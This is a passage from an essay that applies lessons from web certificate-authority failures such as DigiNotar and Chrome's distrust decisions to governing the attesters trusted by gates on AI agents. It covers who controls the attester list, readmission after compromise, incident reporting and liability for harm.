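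Chrome has since used the same approach with two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* dates the announcement to 30 May 2025, and Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* gives the cut-off as 31 July, so the authorities' customers had only two months' notice. Chrome was also due to remove three of DigiCert's root certificates, the top-level certificates from which an authority's others derive their trust, on 1 July 2026. According to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal*, Chrome now requires separate roots for website certificates, and earlier website certificates would again remain valid until they expired.

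A gate could follow the same pattern with an attester that is careless but not compromised. Most attestations for agents last only minutes, so continuing to accept existing ones achieves little, but clients still need time to connect to another attester. Longer-lasting statements, such as a one-year approval of an AI system, could remain valid until they expire if nobody doubts them. There should be no grace period for a stolen key, because the thief can use it for as long as the gate accepts it.

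### Who controls the list of attesters?

Each major browser maker decides which certificate authorities its software trusts, which gives a few companies great power over the rest. Dirkx points out that removing an authority from a browser has much the same effect for that browser's users as revoking all of the authority's certificates. In 2011 the Dutch government could withdraw its own trust in DigiNotar, but it had to ask Microsoft for the extra week.

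Someone also has to choose whose keys a gate accepts. A large hospital could do this itself, but a small clinic would probably adopt a list from an insurer or from its agent's vendor, and the vendor has a reason to prefer lenient attesters. Anyone who can edit the list can also add their own key and sign whatever the gate requires. Changes to the list should therefore require two people and leave a permanent record, and the agent should not be able to make them.

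Chrome keeps trusting a certificate authority only if its value to users exceeds the risk of doing so. This test leaves room for judgement, which helps when a company technically follows every rule but handles its mistakes badly. It also makes decisions harder to predict or contest, and may favour large authorities because more people need them. Fixed limits, such as removal after a certain number of false statements, would be clearer but could encourage attesters to hide mistakes.

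Removal doesn't always imply fault. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, stops trusting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old, according to its *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*. Wilson (2026), in *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*, explains that Mozilla's changes for that month also included removals requested by the certificate authorities themselves and removals that separated website certificates from email certificates. A gate's list should record the reason for each removal so that an auditor can tell whether the attester's old statements are in doubt.

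The conditions for returning to the list should also be public. GlobalSign, another certificate authority, is a cautionary example. IEEE Spectrum reports that a hacker who claimed responsibility for the DigiNotar attack said he had broken into GlobalSign too. GlobalSign said it would stop issuing certificates, investigated, and decided later that month that it could safely resume. Stopping was prudent, but the company had an interest in the result of its own investigation.

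A gate's operator should ask for an outside investigation and new keys before it readmits a compromised attester. It could then begin by relying on the attester only for low-risk facts and checking every answer afterward. The investigation has to come first because a long run of correct answers wouldn't show that the attester had become harder to break into.

### Reporting a compromise and paying for the harm

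*Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists DigiNotar's failure to immediately report the attack as the first of three major issues. According to Dirkx, the company's contract already required it to report serious incidents to the agency that managed the government's certificates. But disclosure threatened the company's survival, which gave it a stronger reason to keep quiet. DigiNotar went bankrupt 23 days after the false Google certificate became public.

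The EU's 2022 NIS2 directive requires companies that issue certificates to tell the authorities within 24 hours about significant incidents affecting that service. A gate's operator could put a similar limit in its contracts and require a warning as soon as the attester suspects that a key has been stolen. The warning should identify the key, give the earliest possible date of the theft and list the genuine statements made since then. The penalty for concealing a compromise should be much larger than that for the compromise itself. It would also help if operators didn't permanently drop every attester that reported promptly, since doing so would give the next one a good reason to hide the problem.

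DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO, first expected the breach to have a minimal effect on its certificate business, but three weeks later it expected significant losses, according to IEEE Spectrum. Dutch prosecutors investigated whether DigiNotar was criminally negligent, but a conviction wouldn't have enabled the bankrupt company to compensate the people whose email the attacker had read. Operators should therefore require insurance from any attester whose mistakes could cost more than it owns.

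The contract can divide the remaining loss according to who could have prevented it. In the ten-day example, the attester would pay for harm from forgeries that gates accepted before it revoked the key, including those from the day it waited after discovering the theft. A clinic would pay if its gate kept accepting the key after notice of the revocation. The clinic should compensate an injured patient first, then recover the money from the attester if the attester was at fault, so that the patient doesn't have to find out which day the thief signed.
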